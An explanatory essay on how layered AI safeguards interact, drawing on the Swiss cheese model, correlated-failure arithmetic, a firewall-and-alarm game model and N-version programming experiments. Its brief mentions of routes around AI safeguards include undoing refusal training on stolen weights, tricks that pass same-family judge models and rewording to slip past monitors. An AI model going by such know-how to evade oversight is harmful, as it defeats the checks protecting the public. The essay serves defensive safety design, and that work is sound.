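# Are AI safety measures complements or substitutes for one another?

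## What it means for safeguards to reinforce or replace one another

AI safeguards are measures that developers take to reduce the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, usually combine several safeguards that act at different stages, from the choice of training data to the checks on each answer. Anyone combining safeguards has to ask how much another would add to those already in place.

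Before training begins, a developer can filter the training data so that a model never learns, for instance, how to make a virus more dangerous. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Monitors check a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flag signs of harm. Some monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. A monitor that blocks what it flags acts as a filter. Access limits restrict who may use a model and what the model may access. Security measures protect its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Before release, staff or outside experts test the model by attacking it and looking for dangerous abilities, while the developer can still act on what they find.

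All of these safeguards fail some of the time, and each carries a safety tax, meaning that it uses money, slows the system down or makes it less capable. Filters also block some harmless requests, which are called false refusals. If two safeguards do the same job, a developer who adopts both takes on two safety taxes for little extra protection. But when each works only alongside the other, adopting just one wastes the money spent on it.

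### Layers with holes

When no single safeguard is reliable enough, engineers use defense in depth, which means placing several safeguards against the same harm so that one can fail without disaster. Nuclear plants have long relied on this principle. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) cite documents in which Google DeepMind and OpenAI also appeal to it.

The usual picture of the idea comes from *Human error*, in which the British psychologist James Reason (2000) compared each layer of defense to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does no damage by itself. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through all of them.

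Reason traced the holes to two causes. Active failures are the slips and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are older weaknesses that designers and managers built in, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. His example of an active failure is Chernobyl, where the operators broke plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems. Several physically separate layers failed for a common reason, because one crew opened holes in them while pursuing a single plan.

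People who use the Swiss cheese model draw different lessons from it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 people, most of them in healthcare quality work, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make a system safer in the model's terms, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though Perneger counted both as correct. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the profession. The model alone does not settle how much another slice is worth, because that depends on where its holes lie relative to the existing holes.

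### Definitions by harm averted

Suppose an AI system would cause 100 units of expected harm with no safeguards. Let v(A) be the harm that safeguard A averts alone, v(B) the harm that safeguard B averts alone, and v(AB) the harm they avert together.

- A and B are complements if v(AB) is greater than v(A) + v(B).
- They are substitutes if v(AB) is no greater than v(A) + v(B). Below equality, having one lowers what the other adds. At exact equality neither affects the other.
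- They are in conflict if v(AB) is smaller than the larger of v(A) and v(B), so that the developer would do better to switch one of them off. Conflict is an extreme form of substitution.

Equivalently, A and B are complements if the amount B adds to a system that already has A, v(AB) − v(A), exceeds v(B), and substitutes if it does not.

Economists make the same comparison for pieces of information. *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2007) gives the example of an army that can intercept the enemy's coded messages and obtain the code. Each is useless without the other, so they are complements. Two advisers who work from the same sources and always agree are substitutes, because a listener who has heard one gains nothing from the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to a person who takes advice from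 an AI system. It states that the advice is worth more alongside the person's own knowledge than by itself exactly when the two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values.

Testing safeguard B in isolation measures v(B). A developer who already has A and is deciding whether to add B needs to know v(AB) − v(A), which can be very different from v(B).

### Two filters and one stream of requests

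Suppose the 100 units of harm come from a fixed stream of harmful requests, and filters A and B each have a miss rate (the share of harmful cases a safeguard lets through) of 10%. Either filter alone averts 90 units. If their misses are independent, B catches 9 of the 10 units that A misses, so together they avert 99. Adding B to A averts only 9 more units, a tenth of what B averts alone, so the filters are strong substitutes.

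Independence is the favorable assumption. Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates and let ρ be the failure correlation, which measures how far the two filters tend to miss the same cases, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The share of harm that gets past both is then

r = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each filter has an indicator that equals 1 when the filter misses a case and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two indicators is r − m₁m₂, their standard deviations are √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)), and ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Solving for r gives the formula. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses it for filters around language models and notes that the common practice of multiplying miss rates assumes ρ = 0.

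With both miss rates at 10%, the formula reduces to r = 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Failure correlation ρ | Harm that gets past both filters | What B adds to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.5 the residual is 5.5%, more than five times the figure under independence, and B adds only 4.5 units. B misses 10% of all harmful requests but 55% of those that A missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that positive correlation shrinks the gain from another layer but does not remove it, as long as the new layer blocks some of what the old one lets through.

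The same numbers show how a filter can improve without making the system safer. At ρ = 0.5, B's 10% miss rate consists of 5.5 percentage points that A also misses and 4.5 that A catches. If engineers retrain B to catch everything in the second group, its miss rate in a separate test falls to 5.5%, but as much harm gets through the system as before.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give two cautions about the formula. First, it holds for two filters that check the same input side by side, but many deployed filters run one after another, and one that rewrites a prompt changes the next one's input. Second, ρ can reach 1 only when the miss rates are equal. If one filter misses 10% and the other misses 30%, ρ can't exceed about 0.51, at which point the weaker filter adds nothing. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes half the gain from combining two filters with equal miss rates, but nearly all of it for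 this pair.

Correlation between failures matters more as developers add layers. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of one in ten billion. If the failures coincide perfectly, the probability stays at one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. A much weaker correlation also greatly raises the risk. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred some shared condition defeats every technique at once, and that otherwise they fail independently. However many layers the developer adds, the joint failure rate then cannot fall below 1%, which is a hundred million times the rate for ten fully independent techniques.

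*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives two examples of such shared conditions in AI filters. A trick that works on a model also works on a judge model from the same family, and two filters that cannot parse Telugu in Latin script both let such text through. Outside AI, separately written computer programs have also failed together.

### Why a fixed stream rules out complements

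Whatever the correlation, two filters in this setting cannot be complements. The proof is a union bound, the rule that the size of two sets combined never exceeds the sum of their sizes. Let S_A be the set of harmful cases that A blocks, S_B the set that B blocks, and weigh each case by the harm it would do. Together the filters avert the weight of every case that lies in at least one set:

v(AB) = w(S_A ∪ S_B) = w(S_A) + w(S_B) − w(S_A ∩ S_B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

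Cases that both filters catch count once in the combined total but twice in the sum of the separate totals. The combined total therefore cannot exceed the sum, and equals it only when the filters catch entirely different cases. This holds even when their misses are negatively correlated. If A and B each miss 10% of cases but never the same ones, together they avert all 100 units, but B adds only 10 to the 90 that A averts alone. The filters also cannot conflict, because together they catch at least as many cases as either does alone.

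The proof assumes that the same harmful cases arise whatever safeguards are in place, that each filter blocks the same cases whether or not the other is present, and that a case is averted whenever either filter blocks it. Complements and conflicts can arise only where one of these assumptions fails.

One safeguard can enable another. A fraud analyst can do little without a log of what users do, and the log prevents nothing if nobody reads it. In the smart-card payment systems described in Hoepman's *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the operator records every transaction, software picks out cards that show signs of fraud, and card readers then refuse those cards. Similarly, a pre-release test that uncovers a dangerous ability in a model averts harm only if the developer can restrict the model and does so.

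Two signals can be complements even when neither is informative alone. Börgers and colleagues construct a pair of signals that each take the value +1 or −1 and whose product always equals the true state of the world. Either signal alone gives no information about that state. If two monitors produced such signals, a system that interpreted their outputs together could identify the state, but one that blocked a request whenever either monitor raised an alarm could not. The rule for combining monitors can therefore determine whether they are complements.

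### Two doors

The assumption of a fixed stream also fails when harm comes from an adaptive attacker, who knows the safeguards and adjusts to them. The Swiss cheese model leaves out such attackers because its holes line up by chance.

Suppose a house has two doors, an expected burglary loss of 100 units, and locks that each stop 90% of the burglars who try them. If burglars pick a door at random, locking either door averts 45 units and locking both averts 90, so the locks neither help nor hinder each other. If every burglar checks both doors first, locking only one averts nothing, because they all use the other. Locking both still averts 90 units, which is more than the sum of what each lock averts alone, so the locks are now complements. They are complements only because burglars can choose the unlocked door.

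In intermediate cases, where a share s of the burglars check both doors, one lock alone averts 45(1 − s) units and the pair still averts 90. The pair therefore averts 90s units more than the sum of the locks' separate effects, so complementarity grows as opponents become more adaptive.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian explains the general theory using a city's defenses. If the city has a single wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the lowest point. The stretches of wall are complements, because raising one is useless while another stays low. If the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest counts, the walls are substitutes, because the lower ones add nothing. Varian showed that in the lowest-point case, the best plan for the whole city puts equal effort into every part, even if some parts cost more to raise. When only the highest wall matters,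 the builder with the lowest costs should do all the work.

Real systems mix the two patterns. Hoepman objects to the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, because a burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house may still set off an alarm. The burglar can choose which door's lock to break, but has to get past the alarm whichever door he chooses. So the relation between two safeguards depends on whether an intruder must defeat both or only one of them.

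In AI, the clearest pair of doors consists of misuse filters and the security of model weights. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can try to get a request past the filters on the developer's service, or can steal the weights and run a private copy. The filters stay behind on the developer's servers, and the thief can undo refusal training with a little further training. Filters are therefore worth little against a group able to steal the weights, and protecting the weights is worth little if the model answers anyone who asks. (A developer who publishes the weights has opened that door to everyone.)

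Most people who might misuse a model could never steal one, so filters and security are a less extreme case than the burglar example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 units of harm come from people who can only use the public service and 30 from groups that can either use it or steal the model. Suppose also that filters stop 90% of harmful requests, security measures stop 90% of thefts, and each attacker makes one attempt. Filters alone avert 63 units, because the capable groups turn to theft. Security alone averts none, because every attacker can still use the public service. Together they avert 90, which is 27 more than the sum of their separate effects, so they are complements. All of that surplus comes from the minority able to switch. No theft of model weights had been publicly documented up to December 2025, so the size of that minority is uncertain. That minority should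 matter more as models become more valuable to steal.

A weak point in one part of a system can let an attack past the safeguards in other parts. In an illustrative calculation with assumed rates, Darapaneni and colleagues consider an assistant that answers questions from a company's files. A model that refuses 60% of crude attacks, an input filter that stops 70% and an output filter that stops 50% together let 6% through. The same three layers stop none of a user's requests for a file that only a colleague may see, because those requests look ordinary. Access control on the individual file cuts the success rate of such requests to 2%. More generally, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), restricted access can reduce the burden on monitoring, but the failure of a critical barrier may open a route that improvements elsewhere cannot close.

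Ordinary people may also take more risks when they feel better protected. This risk compensation changes the cases that safeguards have to handle. It can offset part of a safeguard's benefit, or make a further safeguard on the behavior itself more valuable.

### Units of harm, ratios and ceilings

The verdicts so far depend partly on the choice to count units of harm. On this scale, two safeguards that are each good enough to avert more than half of the same harm will always look like substitutes, because their separate effects add up to more than the total harm.

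Safeguards can look different on a ratio scale, which measures the factor by which each one reduces the remaining harm. Filter A cuts the harm from 100 units to 10, and an independent filter B cuts it from 10 to 1. Each reduces the remaining harm tenfold whether or not the other is present, so neither changes the other's effect on this scale. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5, however, B cuts the remaining harm only from 10 to 5.5, a factor of 1.8. On a ratio scale, then, positively correlated filters are substitutes, independent filters are neutral, and negatively correlated filters, which tend to miss different cases, are complements.

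Units of harm are the right measure for deciding whether B is worth adopting, because they measure what the developer wants to prevent. B can be a substitute for A and still be worth adopting. If the 100 units stand for a catastrophe, the 9 that B averts may justify a large safety tax, even though they are only a tenth of A's value.

When the residual risk, the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place, must stay below a fixed ceiling, the same two safeguards can be complements or substitutes depending on where that ceiling is set. Suppose that a developer may release a model only if no more than 2% of harmful requests get through. Filter A alone lets through 10%, as does filter B alone, so neither is enough to permit release. Together, if they work independently, they let through 1%, and the developer may release the model. The filters are complements here because release requires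 both. If the ceiling were 12%, either filter would be enough and adding the other would make no difference to whether the model could be released, so they would be perfect substitutes.

Börgers and colleagues also found that whether two signals are complements or substitutes can depend on the decision at hand. They therefore apply either label only when it holds in every possible decision problem, and they find that many pairs are neither. In the simple case of two symmetric yes-or-no signals about a yes-or-no question, only perfectly correlated signals count as substitutes. That standard would leave most pairs of safeguards without a label. It is more useful to specify the harm and the decision first, and accept that the label depends on them as well as on the pair.

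Real ceilings are less precise than 2%. Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards before a model with certain dangerous capabilities goes into use, but these typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes a boundary for adequate control but gives no value for it, because some domains may need several criteria and reliability may decline gradually.

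When a developer does work to a strict limit, estimating the failure correlation accurately matters most. In the example with a 2% limit, the two filters meet it only if ρ is at most about 0.11. A developer who multiplies the miss rates will calculate a residual of 1% and release the model. If the true correlation is 0.5, then 5.5% of harmful requests get through, nearly three times the limit.

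## A firewall and an intrusion alarm guarding the same network

Two filters can never conflict if the stream of harmful requests they face is fixed, but the users of a company's network respond to its safeguards. They weigh what they could gain by abusing the network against the chance of punishment, and a new safeguard can change that chance. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) models this as a game between a firm and its users. In the model, a firewall and an intrusion alarm can be complements, substitutes or in conflict, depending on how the firm sets them and how much outside access is worth to it.

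### The firm, its users and its tools

The firm wants to open its network to outside vendors and partners. Some of these outsiders are legal users, whose ordinary business earns the firm money, and the rest are illegal users, who never earn it anything. All insiders count as legal. Anyone who gets in may hack, which here means abusing the system.

A firewall at the edge of the network blocks outsiders who appear unauthorized but does nothing about insiders. Behind it, an intrusion detection system (the alarm) monitors everyone inside and alerts staff to suspicious conduct, but doesn't block anyone. Only a manual investigation, such as a search of the user's log files, can establish whether a user has hacked the system. Each investigation costs money, but if it uncovers a hack, the firm recovers part of the damage and the hacker pays a penalty.

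Both tools compute a score and act when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also flags more innocent users. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu describe each tool by a curve D = F^r, where D is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and r is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for better tools. An alarm with r = 0.5 can detect 20% of hacks while flagging 4% of innocent users, or 80% while flagging 64%.

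The firm picks its tools and then their settings. It then decides how often to investigate while each user decides whether to hack, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Everyone knows the costs and gains. Insiders also know the settings, and outsiders guess them correctly on average.

### How much hacking the firm ends up with

Suppose an investigation costs c = 1 and recovers R = 10 units of damage if the user did hack. Without an alarm, the firm cannot tell one user from another. If fewer than 10% of users hack, an average investigation costs more than it recovers, so the firm stops investigating. Hacking then carries no risk, so more users hack. If more than 10% hack, the firm investigates everyone, and hacking is no longer worthwhile. In equilibrium, the firm must therefore be indifferent about investigating, which requires 10h = 1, where h is the share of users who hack. The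 equilibrium rate is h₀ = c/R, or 10%.

Users must also be indifferent between hacking and not hacking. Let g be the ratio of a hacker's gain to the penalty. In the model, a hacker keeps the gain even when the firm finds out, so the gain equals the expected penalty when the chance of discovery is g. If g is 0.6, the firm investigates 60% of users. Each side's behavior depends on the other side's incentives, so without an alarm, a stiffer penalty reduces the number of investigations but leaves the hacking rate at 10%.

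Now add an alarm. Investigating a flagged user breaks even when 10% of flagged users are hackers, which is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds among flagged users are the odds among all users multiplied by D/F. In equilibrium, then,

h/(1 − h) × D/F = h₀/(1 − h₀), which gives h = cF / (RD − c(D − F)).

If an alarm detects 80% of hacks and falsely flags 10% of innocent users, a flag multiplies the odds that a user is hacking by eight. For those odds to be 1 to 9 among flagged users, they must be 1 to 72 among all users, so about 1.4% of users hack. If more users hacked, every flagged user would be worth investigating.

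This works only if investigating flagged users is enough to make hacking unprofitable, which requires g to be at most D. With g at 0.6, the firm investigates 75% of flagged users and so catches 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of hackers.

A second alarm detects 40% and falsely flags 5%. It also multiplies the odds by eight, so a flagged user is just as suspicious as before. But if the firm investigates every flagged user, it still catches only 40% of hackers, and hacking pays. The firm has to investigate some unflagged users as well. Silence from the alarm is evidence of innocence, since it multiplies the odds of hacking by (1 − D)/(1 − F), about 0.63. Investigating unflagged users breaks even only if 10% of them are hackers, and for that the share among all users has to be higher:

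h = c(1 − F) / (R(1 − D) + c(D − F)) ≈ 15%.

The firm has bought an alarm and now has half as much hacking again.

### Catching hackers and deterring them

The table compares the two alarms at g = 0.6. A hack does 20 units of damage, and an investigation recovers half of it. The costs leave out income from ordinary use.

| | No alarm | Alarm detecting 80% | Alarm detecting 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
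| Users who hack | 10% | 1.4% | 15% |
| Flagged users the firm investigates | n/a | 75% | 100% |
| Unflagged users the firm investigates | 60% (of all users) | 0% | 33% |
| Investigations per 100 users | 60 | 8 | 40 |
| Hackers the firm catches | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cost to the firm per 100 users | 200 | 27 | 250 |

The firm catches the same share of hackers in every column, because that share must equal g. A manager who judged the alarms by that share would see no difference between them.

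Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu split an alarm's value into two effects. The detection effect is what the firm gains from better-targeted investigations if users keep hacking at the same rate. It is worth about 47 units per 100 users for the first alarm and 21 for the second. The deterrence effect is the further change in value when users respond to the alarm. It adds about 125 units for the first alarm and subtracts about 71 for the second. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) had already concluded that a good alarm is valuable because better detection deters hacking, not because of the better detection itself.

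The first alarm holds hacking at 1.4% when g is just below 0.8, but sustains it at 33% when g is just above 0.8.

### How outside access decides the relation

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu sort pairs of tools into the same three categories as the definitions by harm averted, except that they assign zero value to a tool that does harm when used alone. They measure value by the firm's whole payoff, which counts the income lost when the firewall turns away legitimate outside users. Turning these users away is the equivalent of a false refusal.

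Whether the firewall and the alarm are complements or substitutes depends on the cost-to-benefit ratio of outside access, which is the expected damage from admitting an outsider divided by the expected income. If the ratio is below 1, the firm would admit outsiders even without either tool. An alarm that deters hacking reduces the odds of hacking by a factor of D/F, which reduces the ratio by the same factor.

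Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu give a numerical example in which half of all would-be users are outsiders and one outsider in ten is legal. Ordinary use by a legal user earns 50, a hack causes 100 in damage, an investigation costs 2 and recovers half the damage, and g is 0.8. The firewall has r = 0.3 and the alarm has r = 0.5. The first row below applies the model's payoffs to these numbers, and each of the other two rows changes one feature. Values are per 100 would-be users.

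| Case | Firewall alone | Alarm alone | Both | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 50, best settings | 69 | 99 | 149 | Substitutes |
| Income of 28, best settings | 26 | 50 | 90 | Complements |
| Income of 50, firewall too strict | 22 | 99 | 88 | Conflict |

In the first case the cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.83, so the firm admits outsiders anyway. The firewall reduces the traffic, so the alarm has fewer users to deter. The alarm lowers the cost of admitting each illegal outsider, so the firm saves less when the firewall blocks one.

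When income falls to 28, the ratio rises to about 1.5. The firm would now shut out all outsiders if it had no tools or only the alarm. The firewall makes it worthwhile to admit a selected group, and the alarm then makes that group safer to admit.

The strict firewall in the third case blocks 86% of illegal outsiders but also 60% of legal ones. Without an alarm, this firewall is still better than none. Once an alarm cuts the hacking rate from 4% to 3.2%, outsiders are less risky to admit, and the firewall costs more in lost income than it saves in damage.

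When the settings are fixed and the alarm is strong enough to deter intruders, the relationship between the two tools depends on the cost-to-benefit ratio. As the ratio rises, they first conflict, then act as substitutes, then as complements. They conflict again when the ratio is so high that outsiders are not worth admitting even if both tools screen them. An alarm too weak to deter intruders always conflicts with the firewall.

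These conflicts differ in what the firm loses. Adding the strict firewall to the alarm reduces hacks from 3.2 to 1.9 per 100 would-be users, so the conflict comes entirely from the safety tax. The weak alarm makes hacking more common, so it would conflict with the firewall even for someone who cared only about security.

### Setting the two tools together

Conflict disappears when the firm chooses the best settings for both tools. The firm can open the firewall to everyone, close it to all outsiders, or set the alarm's threshold so high that it never sounds. A firm with both tools can therefore reproduce anything it could do with one, so its best result with both cannot be worse. This holds if owning an idle tool costs nothing, as is true in the model. The journal version, *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Cavusoglu, 2009),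 likewise found that the best settings eliminate the conflict and leave the tools as complements or substitutes.

The best alarm detects exactly the share g of hacks. A lower detection rate fails to deter hacking, while raising the rate above g adds false alarms faster than true ones, so each alarm is weaker evidence of a hack and the hacking rate rises slightly. The firewall doesn't change the best detection rate because it imposes no penalty on the users it blocks, and so doesn't affect a user's choice once inside.

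The alarm changes the firewall's best setting. In the numerical example, a firewall working alone should block 54.8% of illegal outsiders, which means also blocking 13.4% of legal ones. With an alarm behind it, the firewall should block 49.4% of illegal outsiders and 9.5% of legal ones. The alarm lowers the expected damage from an admitted illegal outsider from 4 to 3.2 units and raises the expected net gain from a legal one from 44 to about 45, so blocking an illegal outsider prevents less damage and blocking a legal one forfeits slightly more gain.

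With the alarm added and the firewall loosened, about 77 of every 100 would-be users get in, up from 75 with the firewall alone. Hacks still fall from 3.0 to 2.5, because those who get in hack less often. Adding the alarm without loosening the firewall would have cut hacks slightly further, to 2.4, but the firm accepts the difference in exchange for more legal customers. This trade is efficient in the model, though the gain is only about 1 unit out of 149. AI developers who widen access as their safeguards improve may be making a similar trade.

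The alarm's setting is the riskier part of this plan because the optimum is right at the edge of the abrupt switch. If g were slightly above 0.8, the hacking rate would jump to 7% and the firm would suffer 5.4 hacks per 100 would-be users, well above the 3.0 it had with the firewall alone. Tightening the firewall again would barely help. A firm unsure of its opponents' incentives should set the alarm to detect 90% of hacks, which would leave a margin for error and raise the hacking rate only from 3.2% to 3.6%.

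### Evidence from experiments and firms

Laboratory games can directly test whether people respond as the model assumes. Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 100 pairs of participants played 100 rounds as attacker and defender. Some defenders had no alarm, while others had one that was right 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Defenders with no alarm defended in 63% of rounds, and those with the most accurate alarm in only 29%. Attack rates did not change, although the indifference argument predicts that, with this game's payoffs, attacks fall from 20% of rounds without an alarm to about 3% with the best one. The defenders saved effort, as the detection effect implies, but the attackers were not deterred.

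In *The role of information about opponent's actions and intrusion-detection alerts*, Aggarwal and Dutt found the same pattern among 140 participants. An alarm reduced defending but not attacking, while giving players full information about their opponents' actions did reduce attacks. Deterrence may therefore require people to see what the other side does, not just know that an alarm is present.

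Counterintuitively, the model predicts that the defender's penalties determine how often attackers strike. Maqbool, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Security*, tested this with 75 pairs of engineering students. Multiplying the defender's penalty for false alarms by ten should have raised attacks from 33% to 83% of rounds, but they rose only to 45%. Multiplying the penalty for missed attacks by ten should have cut attacks to 8%, but they fell only to 24%. Defenders also reacted to their own penalties. They should have defended in 33% of rounds throughout, but they defended in 31% when the false-alarm penalty was raised and 62% when the missed-attack penalty was raised.

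Evidence from real firms is coarser. Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli firms in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents, partly because many firms buy protection after an attack. To correct for this, the researchers compared firms that had fully implemented a 2017 government directive with firms that had not. After this correction, more precautions meant fewer incidents. For the riskiest large firms, adopting all six basic precautions lowered the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. The study counts precautions and draws no conclusions about particular ones, so it cannot show which pairs reinforce each other.

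*The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments* (Li, Yoo and Kettinger, 2021) found that antivirus and intrusion detection systems in US hospitals reduced breaches from outside. Identity and access controls reduced breaches from inside but increased those from outside. That increase fits the idea that a safeguard can backfire, but it does not test the model's explanation. None of these studies compares a firewall alone, an alarm alone, and the two together.

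### Screening and monitoring AI users

A company that offers an AI model has similar layers. Identity checks and account rules act as the firewall, a monitor that flags conversations acts as the alarm, and staff investigate flagged accounts. Some of the network security model's assumptions fit this setting better than others.

Deterrence requires a penalty larger than the gain. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that an alarm is worth less where penalties are hard to enforce. If a banned user can open another account in minutes, the penalty is close to zero, g exceeds 1, and no detection rate is high enough to deter. Identity checks that keep banned users from returning would then complement the monitor, even if they kept out few people at the start. A monitor that immediately blocks an answer takes away the gain, but the user can try again if failed attempts carry no penalty.

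People who misuse AI for money probably weigh the risks. In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) noted that financial motives had become more common among attackers, while hackers in the 1980s and 1990s cared more about reputation, intellectual achievement and fun. But someone who breaks a model's safeguards to impress others may welcome a harder target, and someone planning mass violence may not care about a ban.

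In the basic model every user might hack, but most people who use an AI system don't want to misuse it. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu also analyze a version in which only illegal outsiders are tempted to hack, and their main results still hold. The proofs for that version, in *Online Supplement B* (2009) to the journal article, show that when the firewall removes some would-be hackers, those who remain hack more often. The share of hackers among admitted users then returns to its previous level, because the firm would stop investigating if it stayed lower.

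That adjustment requires enough would-be hackers among the users. Suppose only one AI user in 10,000 intends serious harm. With the costs of the first example, a flag would have to multiply the odds that a user intends harm by more than 1,100 to make a review worth its cost. With any weaker monitor, the company would review nobody. A weaker monitor could justify reviews if the recoverable damage were much larger. But a review that comes after the user has received dangerous instructions may recover little, and much of the damage falls on strangers, whose losses the company may not count.

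**Known settings and fixed detection rates.** The model assumes that hackers guess the monitor's settings correctly on average. This is plausible for persistent AI users, who can learn a good deal about a monitor by sending it test requests. But the model wrongly limits how they can use that knowledge. Its hackers choose only whether to hack, and the alarm detects the same share of hacks whatever they know, whereas an adaptive attacker will also look for wording that the monitor misses. The model further assumes that hackers who pass the firewall are no better than others at evading the alarm. There is reason to doubt this, since eWeek reported that eight exploits got past all nine next-generation firewalls in a 2013 test.

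Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume that investigations are conclusive, but state that imperfect ones leave their results qualitatively unchanged. A log file may prove that someone copied a database, but a conversation about pathogens may come from a student or a poisoner. For an AI company, each review therefore also risks banning an innocent customer.

Attackers in the model cannot move to another firm, but a user who finds one AI service well guarded can try a competitor or download an open-weight AI model. The first company then sees strong deterrence, even though the public may suffer the same harm from another source.

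The model assumes that the firm cannot commit to investigating, so some hacking must continue to make investigation worthwhile. With the alarm that detects 80% of hacks, if the firm could commit to investigating slightly more than 75% of flagged users, hacking would be unprofitable for every rational user. The firm would then pay only for checks on false alarms, about 7.5 units per 100 users, compared with 27 in the equilibrium. An AI company could try to make such a commitment by publishing its review rate and letting an outside auditor confirm it, without revealing what triggers a flag.

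## Twenty-seven independently written programs that failed together

The firewall and the alarm affect each other because the people they monitor respond to them. Many safeguards handle inputs that don't react to them, so the value of a second safeguard depends on how often it fails on the cases the first one misses. Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions fails together on one input in a million.

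Airbus used two separately written programs in the wing-flap controls of its A310. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. Such a pair is dangerous only when both programs are wrong at once.

### A million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company and was part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor after checking 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a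 given size.

The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each got a different set of tests so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

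Individually, the programs were very good. Twenty-three of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed, and the worst was right on 99%. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but they did so on 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so the teaching at one of them cannot explain the result.

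Their published counts also show that a small correlation can greatly increase joint failures. The average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. The average pair failed together on 13, while independence predicts about 0.4. In the formula for the harm that gets past two filters, this corresponds to a failure correlation of about 0.02. Because each program fails so rarely, the product of two failure rates is tiny, so even this small correlation accounts for nearly all of the joint failures.

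Voting still helped a great deal. Three programs deciding by majority vote failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the three would have failed on about 1.

One of the shared faults was in a test of whether three points lie on a line. A program can check this by computing the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is zero, with the other two points in the same direction, or if it is 180 degrees, with them on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input on which the second failed.

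Another mistake appeared in more programs but caused fewer joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of the four programs failed on the same test only eight times. The number of faults that programs share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together.

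### Hard inputs and independent programmers

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work need not produce independent failures. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

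E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicated.

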